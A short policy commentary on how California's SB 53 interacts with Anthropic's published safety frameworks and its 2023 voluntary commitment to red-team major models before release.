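California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and reports of serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It doesn't require internal and external red-teaming across the five risk areas. But developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so testing that Anthropic describes in its own framework can become a legal duty. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber and CBRN risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.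 Anthropic still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

The companies intended to keep the 2023 promise until comparable regulations came into force. SB 53, a state law, mostly requires disclosure, while the promise was to have insiders and outsiders attack each major model before release, so it would be hard for Anthropic to argue that the law has ended its red-teaming commitment.
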